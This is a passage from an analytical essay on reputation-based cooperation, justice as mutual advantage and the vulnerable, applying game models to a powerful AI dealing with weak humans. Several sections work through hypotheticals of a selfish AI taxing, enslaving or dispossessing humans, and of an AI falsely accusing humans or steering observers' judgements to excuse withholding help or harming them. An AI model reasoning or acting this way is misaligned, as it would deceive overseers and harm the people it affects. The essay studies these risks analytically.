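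This doesn't happen under L1 and L2, because a donor in bad standing is supposed to help others in bad standing. The poor therefore try to help everyone, including each other. Martinez-Vaquero describes this as sympathetic behaviour that keeps bad reputations from spreading among people who weren't able to help. But these rules are also somewhat less effective at punishing people who earned a bad reputation by refusing to help.

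Inequality also helps intolerance spread. Populations that would resist intolerance if both groups were equally well off can become vulnerable when one is poorer, even if total wealth stays the same. Minorities under high economic stress are especially susceptible. Once one group has become intolerant, the other almost always follows. Changing the distribution of wealth cannot bring a wholly intolerant population back to tolerance, so redistribution works best before intolerance spreads. L7 and L8 are exceptions, since earlier work found that they resist intolerance under any circumstances.

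Intolerance in the model often starts among the disadvantaged, so the result should not be read as a prediction that the strong will turn against the weak. The more important finding for weak agents concerns observers who cannot tell inability from unwillingness. If the benefit of help is twice its cost, the strong would profit from including anyone who succeeds in more than half of their attempts to help. But a rule that treats every failure as a refusal will still often give a bad label to someone who succeeds 60% of the time.

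*When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (2024) models donors who sometimes judge recipients by their group's reputation instead of their own, and finds that this habit can persist even when it lowers cooperation. In one test under stern judging, a fixed 20% of the population never helped and the other 80% were discriminators. Cooperation was lower than without the 20%, but stereotyping followed much the same pattern. An able member of a mostly weak group could therefore lose help because others in the group are unable to give it.

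### Do people reward the amount or the sacrifice?

An observer who knows how much money a donor has might judge a gift by the share given. Someone with 100 francs who gives 20 and someone with 20 who gives 4 have each given a fifth. They earn the same reputation if observers judge by share, but the richer donor earns a better one if observers judge by amount.

*Propagation of Economic Inequality Through Reciprocity and Reputation* (Hackel and Zaki, 2018) reports two economic games in which participants received different amounts of money and could share it. People reciprocated more towards wealthier givers than poorer ones, even when both had been equally generous. Wealthier givers also gained better reputations, and other participants then invested more money in them.

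A model of learning by reward described these differences well. People who learned more from how much money they received than from how generous the giver was came to prefer the rich. Most participants still took some account of generosity. Hackel says in the Association for Psychological Science's news release about the study, *How Reciprocity Can Magnify Inequality*, that people reciprocate "a little more" with the wealthy and sometimes give the most back to those who need it least.

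When observers judge agents by the amount they give, agents that can give only a little earn less standing for the same effort. Judging by the share they give instead does not help agents that have nothing to give.

A strong helper, by contrast, can earn a good reputation with gifts that take almost nothing from it, if observers partly reward the amount given. In the donation game, *c*, what the helper gives up, might be tiny for a powerful AI while *b*, what the recipient gains, was still large for humans. Even a slight improvement in its reputation could then make helping worthwhile. However, Hackel and Zaki's participants were judging people who had given to partners able to contribute, often the participants themselves, so the results don't show that an observer would value a large gift to someone who could never contribute.

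### When the weak still make something the strong want

In the models so far, the strong needed a reputational reason to help because the weak had nothing to offer. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) considers humans who are weak but still productive. The AI's goal is to make paperclips, and it gives no weight to human welfare. It needs zinc, which the humans own, and can either buy it or steal it. Nobody else is watching, so reputation plays no part.

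In the first version of the model, humans can still punish theft. The AI would earn most by stealing without being punished, less by trading, and least by stealing and being punished. It trades if the threat of punishment is credible, which it is when humans lose less by punishing the AI than by letting it keep the zinc.

Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives humans somewhere to go. If the local AI steals everything, they move some of their production to the territory of a rival AI that takes less. The local AI can avoid this by taking only part of the zinc. Let *S* be what it gets by stealing everything in the first round, *s* what it gets in each later round once people have left, and *T* what it gets in every round by taking only part. It restrains itself if

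*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *δ* is how much it values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. If *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, then *δ* must be at least 4/8, or one half. An AI that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one does better with restraint.

The same condition applies when humans have nowhere to go, except that *s* is now low because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson borrows this argument from economist Mancur Olson's work on autocrats, who gain from taxing their subjects steadily instead of plundering them once. He thinks an AI would probably be patient enough because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

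In the last version, the AI can deal with humans only once, so it has no future taxes to lose. Humans respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves the AI almost nothing to steal. To get more zinc, it has to pay in advance. It will do this if trade, discounted for the delay, is worth at least as much as leaving the humans alone. Thompson adapts this from research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa, where people used credit to trade with those who could have robbed them. He describes humans as worse off here than under the taxing AI. But under the model's payoffs, successful trade on credit gives them the full value of their zinc, which is more than they keep under taxation.

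Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This conclusion depends on human output remaining valuable. He argues that it could remain valuable even if the AI were better than humans at making zinc, because the AI's computing power might be more useful for designing nanomachines. This argument from comparative advantage shows that the AI could gain by trading with humans who are already there, but not that it would gain more than by using their land, energy and materials in some other way. If machines could produce more zinc with the same resources, a patient AI would have more reason to replace the humans than to tax them.

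Restraint of this kind also allows very poor treatment. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave humans, and argues that it would still provide food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them. By the same reasoning, it would have no incentive to provide these to people too old or ill to work.

Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect of its projects. He suggests that humans could pay it to do less damage, and that they would be willing to pay more to prevent greater harm. But an AI that needed nothing from them would have no use for the payment.

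## Can self-interested agents keep up a rule of aiding those who never contribute?

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice, and the creatures would have no right to property. In Hume's view, rules of justice exist because they are useful, and the strong have no use for rules that protect those who cannot hurt them.

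Hume was uneasy about where this could lead. Sugden (2021) points out in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection* that Hume goes on to discuss European settlers in the Americas, who were tempted to see the native peoples as creatures of this sort and often dropped the restraints of humanity along with those of justice.

The passage is now a standard reference in debates about justice as mutual advantage. On this view, justice is a set of rules that self-interested people keep because each does better when everyone keeps them. *Contractarianism and cooperation* (Stark 2009) explains why very strong agents would have no reason to accept such rules. The rules would forbid them to exploit or exclude the weak, and the weak could offer nothing to compensate.

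According to the vulnerability objection, a theory with this consequence is not a theory of justice, because severely ill or disabled people are among the first whom justice should protect. Some theorists accept the consequence, including the philosopher David Gauthier, who wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

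*Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) distinguishes two ways of being vulnerable. A person may be unable to add to what others have, or unable to threaten it. Someone who adds something, but less than they need to take out, still counts as vulnerable. A weak agent is vulnerable in both ways.

In *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, Andreou (2017) disputes Hume's premise and argues that rules of restraint can benefit both sides even when their power is very unequal. But if one side has nothing to give, the strong must get their benefit from someone else. Two games show how that could work.

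### The Mutual Aid Game

Sugden introduced the Mutual Aid Game in 1986 as a model of a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker was too ill or injured to work, the others took up a voluntary collection.

In each period of the game, one randomly chosen worker falls sick, and each of the others decides whether to contribute. Everyone starts in good standing. If the sick worker is in good standing, all the others are supposed to contribute. Otherwise, none of them should. A worker who skips a required contribution loses good standing and regains it by making the next required one. After each period, the game ends with a fixed probability.

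Suppose there are six workers, and each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the sick worker, who therefore receives 15 in total. A worker who skips one contribution saves 1. But if the game continues, there is a one-in-six chance that this worker falls sick in the next period, before making up for it, and misses out on 15. That is an expected loss of 2.5. In general, with *n* workers, a contribution costing *c* and worth *b*, and a chance *δ* that another period follows, contributing is worthwhile if

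*δ* ≥ *nc* / ((*n* − 1)*b* + *c*).

With these numbers, *δ* must be at least 37.5%. The formula also accounts for the chance that the worker falls sick several times in a row before regaining good standing.

Now suppose that one of the six, the vulnerable worker, can never contribute but falls sick as often as the others. If observers treat this inability as refusal, the vulnerable worker loses good standing the first time a colleague is ill and never gets it back. Sugden changes the rule only so that vulnerable workers always count as being in good standing. Anyone who refuses to contribute when the vulnerable worker is sick then loses standing, as they would for refusing an able colleague, and the others will not contribute to their next collection. An able worker now receives 12 when sick instead of 15, because only four colleagues can contribute, and the minimum *δ* rises to about 46%.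 Self-interested workers can still keep up the rule, though it is a little harder than in a group of six able workers.

In *Three essays on indirect reciprocity*, Marietta Leina (2024) calls this status "honorary good standing" and discusses it for the case where everyone knows who cannot help. Private disabilities need a separate analysis because a healthy worker could claim to have one.

### The Provider-Recipient game

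In the Mutual Aid Game, the vulnerable have good standing because the rule gives it to them. Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, presents a game in which they have good standing without a special exemption. He argues that the vulnerability objection depends on a "Contribution Requirement", which says that only those who can and do contribute have a claim to a share of what cooperation produces. He thinks a theory of mutual advantage can do without this requirement.

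The version in the later book *Strategic Justice*, as Eriksson describes it, runs over many rounds with no fixed end. In each round, everyone meets a different partner. One of the two may be a provider, who produces a good and decides how to divide it. An active recipient can accept the provider's offer or reject it, and rejection destroys the good for both. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider decides alone. Most people move between the three roles by chance, but some may be inactive all their lives.

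The strategy that protects the vulnerable has three parts:

- A provider offers half to an innocent partner and nothing to a guilty one.
- An active recipient accepts any offer from an innocent provider and rejects any offer from a guilty one, however generous.
- A person becomes guilty by offering less than half to an innocent partner, and is innocent otherwise.

Someone who is always inactive never makes an offer, so she can never become guilty. Unlike in most of the earlier models, observers here judge a person only when she has something to share.

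Suppose a whole good is worth 10 to one person and half of it is worth 7, because the first half meets the most urgent needs. A community has six members, five able and one permanently inactive. In each round, three of the able members are providers, one is an active recipient and one is temporarily inactive. Each provider is equally likely to meet any of the three recipients. Over time, an able member is a provider in three rounds out of five, an active recipient in one and an inactive recipient in one.

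| What providers do | Average payoff per round, able member | Average payoff per round, permanently inactive member |
|---|---|---|
| Share with everyone | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Share with everyone except the permanently inactive | 7.6 | 0 |
| Share only with active recipients | 6.8 | 0 |
| Share with nobody | 6.0 | 0 |

A provider who keeps the whole good when paired with the permanently inactive member gains 3 in that round (10 instead of 7) and is guilty from then on. As a recipient, the guilty provider now gets nothing. As a provider, they lose the good whenever they meet an active recipient, and keep all of it in the other two cases out of three. Their average payoff is therefore 3/5 × 2/3 × 10 = 4 per round, compared with 7 for an innocent member. Sharing is worthwhile if

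gain from one refusal ≤ (*δ*/(1 − *δ*)) × loss in each later round,

where *δ* is again the chance of another round, and *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is the average number of rounds still to come. Both the gain and the loss are 3, so the provider should share if they expect at least one more round on average, that is, if *δ* is at least 50%.

### Who punishes a provider who neglects the vulnerable?

The victim cannot punish the offender, so everyone else has to. Providers gain by punishing, because a provider who meets a guilty recipient keeps the whole good, which is worth 3 more than sharing it, and stays innocent. This is justified defection, and it lets the strategy avoid a common difficulty with punishment, which is that someone must take a loss to carry it out.

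Active recipients have a harder task because they have to reject offers from guilty providers. A guilty provider who expects rejection might as well offer nothing, and the recipient loses nothing by rejecting that. But if the provider offers half, accepting would be worth 7 to the recipient. In Eriksson's summary, guilt depends only on what people offer, so a selfish recipient would accept. If accepting also made the recipient guilty, rejecting the offer would be worthwhile only if the later losses of 3 per round added up to at least 7, which requires *δ* to be at least 70%.

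In the example, though, the rule can hold even if recipients accept bribes. If they accepted the smallest possible offers, a guilty provider could keep almost the whole good every time and average nearly 6 per round. That is still about 1 less than an innocent member gets, because nobody shares with the guilty. A provider who refused to share once would gain 3 and then lose about 1 per round, so providers would keep sharing if they expected at least three more rounds, which means a *δ* of about 75%.

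All of this assumes that a new partner knows whether a provider once withheld everything from someone who could not complain, and whether that person was innocent at the time. The vulnerable may be poorly placed to report such treatment.

### The same game has an equilibrium that neglects them

The able members could make just one change to the rules, so that withholding a share from the permanently inactive member no longer makes a provider guilty. Each able member would then get 7.6 per round instead of 7, and the inactive member would get nothing. This gain of 0.6 corresponds to the previous section's *wc*, the cost of including the weak.

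The neglectful rule is just as stable as the protective one, as with the two rules in the previous section. A provider who refused a temporarily inactive member would become guilty and fall from 7.6 to 4, so a *δ* of about 45% is enough to keep providers sharing with one another. That is slightly less than the protective rule needs, because providers have more to lose under the neglectful rule.

Both rules are therefore equilibria for any *δ* of at least 50%, and the game alone doesn't determine which one agents will follow. Game theorists have long known that repeated games can have a great many equilibria. Eriksson objects that almost any behaviour can be stable among selfish agents with a suitable system of punishment, and asks why they would set up one that punishes people for neglecting the vulnerable when they would all be better off without it.

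Vanderschraaf's answer relies on everyone being inactive some of the time. He finds that even an unlucky provider who only ever meets inactive recipients does better under universal sharing than under sharing with active recipients alone, provided they are inactive themselves more than 29.29% of the time. The figure fits a scale that values a share at its square root, so that half the good is worth about 0.707 of the whole. If the person is inactive for a fraction *p* of the time and a provider for the rest, universal sharing gives them 0.707 in every round, while the other rule gives them 1 − *p* on average, which is less once *p* exceeds 0.293.

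Eriksson replies that this is the wrong comparison. Able people may well prefer universal sharing to a rule that abandons them whenever they are ill, but they would do better still with a rule that covers everyone except the permanently inactive (7.6 instead of 7 in the example). She finds no reason in the model why others would still choose to share with someone who is inactive almost all the time.

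Her objection depends on people being able to tell who is permanently inactive. If they could not, the able members in the example would choose to help all inactive people, for a payoff of 7, rather than none, for a payoff of 6.8. But Eriksson thinks permanent and severe disabilities are usually easy to identify in practice. She finds the theory more promising as an explanation of how people came to feel that they should share with the vulnerable. For most of human history, it may not have been worth the effort to work out which of the sick would recover.

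That explanation works only as long as it is hard to tell temporary disabilities from permanent ones. An agent that could easily tell the difference would not have this reason to share with both groups.

### Do the vulnerable contribute after all?

Another way to defend the theory is to argue that nobody is really vulnerable, and Eriksson considers several arguments of this kind. One is that society could be redesigned to let more people contribute, since someone who cannot walk is much less disabled in a city with ramps than in one with stairs. Selfish agents would pay for this, or for rehabilitation, only if the extra contributions were worth more to them than the cost.

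Others have suggested that severely disabled people contribute by trusting others, which raises the general level of trust, or by loving those who look after them. Eriksson doubts that the extra trust would make up for the resources used to support them. She also points out that if love were their contribution, their food would depend on making a provider feel loved, and the provider could abuse this power without risking their own share.

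Another suggestion is that everyone can contribute by obeying the law, but selfish agents would not reward restraint from someone who could do no damage even by trying. A rule of leaving one another in peace also wouldn't feed anyone who cannot work. Eriksson (2024), writing in Swedish, still held that none of the replies to the vulnerability objection solves the problem.

These arguments cover some people who looked vulnerable at first, like the worker in the previous section who helps more than one time in five, but not anyone whose contribution stays below what they receive.

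Dropping the Contribution Requirement altogether would include everyone, but Eriksson argues that this adds a moral assumption to a theory that was supposed to start from self-interest alone. Vanderschraaf had criticised Gauthier for a similar move, because Gauthier's bargainers start with property rights already in place. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, also worries that Vanderschraaf goes beyond mutual advantage, as he accuses others of doing.

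The philosopher John Rawls openly makes the moral assumption that bargaining power should play no part in deciding what is just. As Stark explains, this is why his bargainers choose rules without knowing their own abilities. Because they might turn out to be weak, they have a reason to protect the weak, as did the agents in the previous section who faced the same uncertainty. Rawls also assumes that all citizens can cooperate fully. Stark defends this as a way of treating justice for those who cannot as a separate question, without weakening their claims.

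### How much protection should a theory of justice guarantee?

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (Van Schoelandt, 2022) separates three objections that are easily confused. One is that mutual advantage could not possibly protect the vulnerable. A single example of a stable rule that protects them is enough to refute this, and Vanderschraaf's game provides one.

Another complaint is that the protection is contingent. Justice requires equal basic concern for the vulnerable and everyone else in every relevant situation, but the game shows only that the vulnerable can be protected in some situations. Van Schoelandt concedes that mutual advantage theorists cannot guarantee protection. They have to argue that such a guarantee is too much to ask of any conception of justice.

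The strength of that reply depends on the theory's purpose. If the theory is meant to explain how protection can arise among selfish people, showing that a protective equilibrium is possible is an achievement. It helps much less in judging whether the vulnerable will be safe, because the neglectful rule is an equilibrium too. Eriksson notes that Vanderschraaf claims only that rational, self-interested agents *can* agree to share equally, not that they will.

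The remaining objection is that protection is unlikely. Van Schoelandt treats this as a question for further research into what makes inclusion more or less likely and what creates vulnerability. He argues that the theory easily covers people who are temporarily vulnerable. Very few societies have held that people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep.

Marietta Leina ran helping games in which some players faced higher costs for helping than others. Leimar and Hammerstein's modified version of good standing supported reciprocal help by allowing "clubs" to form among players with lower costs. In later experiments, Sugden's stricter original rule sustained reciprocal cooperation most effectively. The clubs suggest that a reputation system can work well for people with low costs without including everyone else. Players with high costs could still help, however, so these experiments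 don't test how people would treat someone who never can.

### Sugden's defence of Hume

Sugden accepts that a rule of aiding the vulnerable can be stable, but denies that stability makes the rule mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid spreading from small agreements, such as two farmers helping with each other's harvests. No self-interested farmer would make such an agreement with someone who could never help in return.

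The disagreement is partly about what to compare the protective rule with. In the six-person example, able members get 6 per round if nobody shares and 7 if everyone does, so the rule benefits everybody compared with no sharing. But able members get 0.6 less than they would under the neglectful rule. Vanderschraaf's definition of mutual advantage uses the first comparison, while Eriksson's criticism relies on the second.

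Sugden doesn't think Hume needs to win this argument, because Hume never claimed that people owe the vulnerable nothing. Hume thought a father has a duty to care for his children and the rich have a duty to share what they can spare with those in need. On Sugden's reading, these duties of humanity can be as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and differ from duties of justice only in the feelings that give rise to them. Sympathy leads people directly to care for a child, whereas they come to value repaying debts only once they see the value of the general rule.

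Salter, in *Hume and mutual advantage*, likewise argues that Hume did not endorse excluding disabled people from justice. In his view, mutual advantage explains only how institutions such as property and promising began. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, asks how much protection humanity offers. Hume's example of the settlers is not reassuring, since they abandoned humanity as well as justice.

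But Sugden also explains how humanity and self-interest can work together. Once able workers have set up a mutual-aid scheme, it is a small step from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Hume noticed that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". It would also be inhumane to refuse such important insurance to people who cannot pay in through no fault of their own. The able adopt the inclusive rule for these reasons, and each then has a selfish reason to keep it.

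When someone harms another by deliberately breaking a rule that everyone expects to be kept, the victim feels resentment and bystanders sympathise. Hume's creatures could not make anyone feel the effects of their resentment, but bystanders who shared it could. This works only if the bystanders already sympathise with the weak. Selfish agents could keep an established rule going, but sympathy, or the habit of extending general rules, has to start it.

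### Which creatures would the rule include?

Vanderschraaf worries that his theory is too inclusive, and concludes that this is the real problem for its defenders. Without a Contribution Requirement, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures.

The permanently inactive member of the six-person community only receives, so the calculation would be the same if she were replaced by a pigeon that could benefit from half a good. Providers who neglected the pigeon would become guilty, and others would refuse to share with them. There is also an equilibrium that excludes the pigeon, and every able member is better off in it.

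In *Strategic Justice*, Vanderschraaf expects communities to limit membership to humans in practice, because species is a conspicuous place to draw the line. That would help people coordinate on who belongs, but it doesn't justify drawing the line there, and other kinds of agents might find a different line more conspicuous.

As in the previous section, a protective rule could benefit everyone only if few members of the community are permanently inactive, as pigeons would be. In this example, once such members make up more than two sevenths of the community, each able member would be a provider in more than 70% of rounds, and the able would do better with no sharing at all.

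## When does a rule let the strong refuse the weak without losing standing?

The protective rules in the previous section make an exception for people with a bad reputation. Workers in the Mutual Aid Game owe nothing to a colleague in bad standing, and providers may keep the whole good when they meet someone guilty. These rules protect the vulnerable only because observers never think badly of them. If observers did, the same rules would let everyone refuse them.

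### Why stable rules need the exception

This exception is justified defection. Without it, agents in good standing would help everyone, and defectors could live off them.

Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, tested 1,048,576 combinations of an assessment rule and an action rule. They looked beyond the donation game to other dilemmas, such as the stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Of these combinations, 1,024 stood out as both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all 1,024, agents in good standing cooperate with good partners and refuse bad ones.

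A rule is stable in every dilemma studied only if observers also penalize agents who cooperate with bad partners. Simple standing doesn't do this, so unconditional cooperators can invade it in stag hunts.

The donation game is less demanding. Under Kim and Murase's condition, a donor who refuses a bad recipient must lose less in reputation than the direct cost of helping. If a good label is worth 4 and helping costs 1, a rule that always approves of helping can condemn at most a quarter of these refusals.

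### How the exception becomes an excuse

Suppose an AI protects a human population while other strong agents watch. With the same numbers, stopping would save the AI 1 but lose it a good label worth 4, so it continues. Then the humans acquire a bad label, and the AI stops protecting them. Observers who use simple standing or stern judging give the AI a good label because the recipients were bad, so it saves 1 and loses nothing. Under stern judging, it would have lost its good label by continuing to help.

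A selfish AI therefore gains 1 from the humans' bad label each time it would otherwise have had to help. Over a hundred such occasions, it would gain overall from damaging their reputation as long as doing so reduced its payoff by less than 100. Motive doesn't affect the label under these assessment rules, so an AI that wanted an excuse to stop helping gets the same label as one that regretted stopping.

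People can convince themselves of such excuses. *Conveniently Upset* (Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2015) used a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to take from a recipient. Recipients could accept a side payment in return for a smaller total. Dictators who could take more of the recipient's tokens did take more. They were also more likely to believe that recipients had accepted side payments, even when they could win a prize for accuracy. An AI might not distort its beliefs this way, but it would have a similar incentive to.

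### Three ways for humans to get a bad label

Observers may mistake inability for refusal, as they do in some of the earlier models. A community of AIs might record who contributes to its shared projects and count humans as freeloaders because they can't do the work.

How long an agent stays in bad standing depends on the rule. Peña and colleagues found that the combinations of strategy and rule that are stable across the widest range of dilemmas use a strategy they call contrite, in which an agent in bad standing makes amends by cooperating with whomever it meets next. Under the rules that go with this strategy, an agent that cannot help stays in bad standing unless an observer makes a mistake. These rules are therefore especially harsh on the weak if their failures to help count against them.

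Humans may also earn a bad label through real wrongs. They kill billions of animals a year for food, and observers might object to how they treat AI systems. A rule meant to protect humans as the weak party could then work against them, because humans are strong compared with chickens. If observers give a bad label to anyone who mistreats a weak agent in good standing, many humans will already have one when the AI decides whether to help them. The rule then lets the AI refuse them, whether or not the AI cares about chickens.

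With only two labels, observers also can't tell how serious a wrong was. Someone who once neglected a pet and someone who tortured animals for years could have the same bad label, and an AI could refuse to help either without penalty.

Finally, the label may rest on false or careless reports. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* points out that the basic models usually assume everyone has the same, honest information. *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases* describes how inaccurate reputations can lead people to punish the wrong individuals, which creates more bad reputations. The weak are especially exposed to such reports because a strong agent may be the only witness to its dealings with them, and it gains if observers think badly of them.

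### Who assigns the label, and can observers check it?

Schmid and colleagues explain that in many models, a central authority in effect assigns each reputation and everyone adopts it. If the AI controlled that authority, it could authorize its own refusals. An independent authority would make this harder, but if the AI deceived it even once, every observer would turn against the humans at once.

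When observers form their own opinions, the AI has to persuade more of them that humans are bad. By the earlier thresholds for private opinions, refusing humans becomes worthwhile under simple standing once more than 75% of observers consider humans bad, and under stern judging once more than 37.5% do.

Suppose instead that observers investigate some refusals and give the AI a bad label if its accusation was false. Refusing on a false pretext saves the AI 1, but it loses 4 if observers investigate. A selfish AI would therefore lie only if the chance of an investigation were below 25%.

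Checking helps less with the other two routes. If humans did mistreat animals, an investigation will confirm it. If they didn't help because they couldn't, an investigation will confirm that they didn't help, so observers also need to ask whether they could have.

A group can also end up in bad standing without anyone lying. *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) modelled groups whose members share reputations only with one another. Simple standing and stern judging led to favouritism towards insiders, even though everyone judged insiders and outsiders by the same standard. AIs that mostly exchanged information among themselves could come to favour one another over humans in the same way.

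### How do people judge justified defection?

*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three scenario experiments with 200 participants each. In the first, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker either always covers for others or often takes nights off for selfish reasons. In the second, someone asks a neighbour for personal advice. In the third, a giving game, the recipient gave either every time or never in the last five rounds as donor.

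Participants rated the donor on three statements, for a total score from 3 to 15 with a midpoint of 9. The median scores below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Donor's choice | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |

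Justified defection scored exactly in the middle each time. Participants' ratings clustered around neutral, but if some had followed image scoring and others simple standing, the ratings should have formed two peaks, one bad and one good. Yamamoto and his co-authors conclude that people withheld judgement, but acknowledge that some may not have known what to think.

*Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025) also examined how the donor's own reputation affects judgments. Participants each judged one case, giving 1,850 responses across 18 conditions in which the donor and the recipient each had a good reputation, a bad one or none. Helping generally raised the donor by one level, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good, and refusing lowered the donor by one. But refusing a bad recipient, known as justified defection,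 left the donor's level unchanged, so participants rated a good donor as good, a donor with no reputation as neutral, and a bad donor as bad.

If observers judged an AI in this way, it could refuse to help humans with a bad label and keep its standing. But if its reputation were neutral, helping them would raise it to good. If its reputation were already good, helping them would bring no visible gain on this three-level scale. The rule people use resembles the "Staying" rule of Sasaki and colleagues, except that people still give credit for helping someone bad.

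*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reports similar judgements from 604 participants, who rated donors from 0 to 100. They scored refusing a bad recipient about 16 points higher than refusing a good one, and helping a good recipient about 4 points higher than helping a bad one. Having a bad recipient seemed to excuse refusal about equally well whether the donor and recipient belonged to the participant's own group or to another.

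Oddly, participants were more willing to give money to donors who had refused a good recipient than to those who had refused a bad one. The choices were hypothetical and the researchers have no clear explanation for the result, but it suggests that a better rating may not bring more help.

The earlier experiments that the paper reviews also had mixed results. In one, conditional cooperators considered only the donor's action about twice as often as they considered both the action and the recipient. Observers who ignore the recipient's record won't excuse a donor for refusing to help someone with a bad record.

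All three papers used Japanese participants, so the results may differ elsewhere. A more important limitation here is that the bad recipients could have helped and didn't. In the 2025 example, the recipient rarely covers for colleagues "even when he has the time". Participants might have been much less forgiving of a donor who refused someone unable to work nights.

### Refusing help and doing harm

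In the donation game, a refused recipient is no worse off than before. But a strong AI could also take people's land or kill them, and observers who excuse refusing to help don't have to excuse these harms.

In Kim and Murase's model with costly punishment, observers can allow justified defection (refusing to help a bad recipient) without allowing justified harm. Kim and Murase identify six ways to judge a donor's treatment of bad recipients that are compatible with stable cooperation when donors refuse such recipients. A donor who harms a bad recipient gets a good label under three of them and a bad label under the other three. Under one of the six, a donor gets a good label for either helping or refusing a bad recipient but a bad label for harming it. Judging donors this way adds no conditions to those that cooperation already needs.

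Condemning harm undermines cooperation only when reputations are rarely known. With *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, cooperation without punishment requires reputations to be known more than 20% of the time. Suppose punishment lowers the donor's payoff by 0.5 and the recipient's by 4. A bad reputation then lowers its holder's payoff by 9 instead of 5, and cooperation can survive if reputations are known just over 11% of the time. Between 11% and 20%, a ban on harm would prevent cooperation that punishment could have sustained.

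The model assumes that harming someone lowers the donor's payoff, but an AI that wanted people's land would gain by harming them. If observers excused refusal but condemned harm, and a good label was worth 4, the AI would leave the land alone only if the land was worth less than 4. If observers also excused harm to recipients with a bad label, any gain would be enough for the AI to take those recipients' land.

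Observers would also have to agree on what counts as harm. If an AI shuts down a power grid it built and runs, it could claim it has merely stopped helping. People who closed their own power stations because they relied on the grid would call it harm. The more humans depend on an AI, the more damage it can do by withdrawing help.

### What would the safeguards cost?

Observers could excuse agents that were unable to help, but some able agents would then pretend to be unable. If a good label is worth 4 and helping has a cost of 1, refusing has to earn a bad label more than a quarter of the time, as before, so cooperation breaks down only when observers accept more than 75% of false excuses. Murase and Hilbe find the same limit for "generous scoring", in which observers ignore who the recipient was and approve of a fraction 1 − *c*/*b* of refusals. At that level, donors are indifferent between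 helping and refusing. Observers can therefore be fairly lenient about inability, especially when it is visible and hard to fake.

Another safeguard is to require evidence before treating anyone as bad. Kim and Murase compare the rule of helping unknown recipients to the principle of "innocent until proven guilty". The drawback is that defectors also get help when nobody can prove what they did. If observers know 30% of reputations well enough to act on them, and a stricter standard of proof cuts this to 15%, the share falls below the same 20% threshold and the stricter standard would undermine cooperation.

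Observers could also judge someone by more than one act. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach when people form their own opinions. According to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, one version, "look twice, forgive once", can sustain cooperation without gossip or public institutions, even when people judge by different norms.

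In a simple version, observers check two of an agent's past acts at random and consider it good unless both were bad. An agent that succeeds in helping 60% of the time would fail both checks 16% of the time, so it would be in good standing 84% of the time, compared with 60% if observers checked only one act. An agent that can never help would still fail both checks every time.

This tolerance also gives the strong some room to neglect the weak. Suppose a fifth of an AI's recipients are weak, and it refuses all of them but helps everyone else. It saves an average of 0.2 per round. Both checks find a refusal only 4% of the time, so it loses an average of 0.16 if a good label is worth 4. The AI makes a small net gain, as it would whenever the weak make up less than a quarter of its recipients.

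### Can a bad reputation recover?

Letting agents make amends can increase stability. When two contrite agents in bad standing meet in a game where both choose at once, both cooperate and regain good standing. If *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, each earns 4 in that round and 4 in the next. An agent that defects instead earns 5 at first but loses 1 in the next round, when it has to cooperate with a partner who refuses it, for a total of 4 instead of 8. Peña and colleagues use this comparison to explain why contrite strategies resist invasion.

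This would let humans who earned a bad label through real wrongs regain their standing by treating animals or AI systems better. It would not help those who are unable to help anyone.

Some of the rules covered by Murase and Hilbe's theory could help weak agents, because observers also reassess the recipient. Such rules can reflect the tendency to think better of victims of selfish acts than they may deserve. If being refused once restored a recipient's good label, a weak agent whose failures count against it would be in good standing about half the time, even though it never helped anyone.

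The same would be true of a defector, however, so a bad label would deter defection less. Ordinarily, an agent with a bad label misses one benefit, on average, before its next turn as donor. If being refused once removes the label, the expected loss is only *b*/2. Helping is then worthwhile only if *b* is more than twice *c*, rather than just greater than *c*.

### Individuals or groups?

Observers who judge each human separately won't blame a newborn for factory farming. In *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?*, observers who rely on stereotypes judge one random member of a group and apply the result to everyone in it. If a tenth of humans were bad, all humans would be labeled bad about a tenth of the time. Some group rules are harsher and cut off help to everyone because of one bad member.

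Cooperation is more stable when agents judge individuals by their own conduct instead of by stereotypes. When reputations were public and discriminators used stereotypes for two thirds of their decisions, defectors could invade and universal defection was the only stable outcome, because an individual's own conduct had too little effect on how others treated it.

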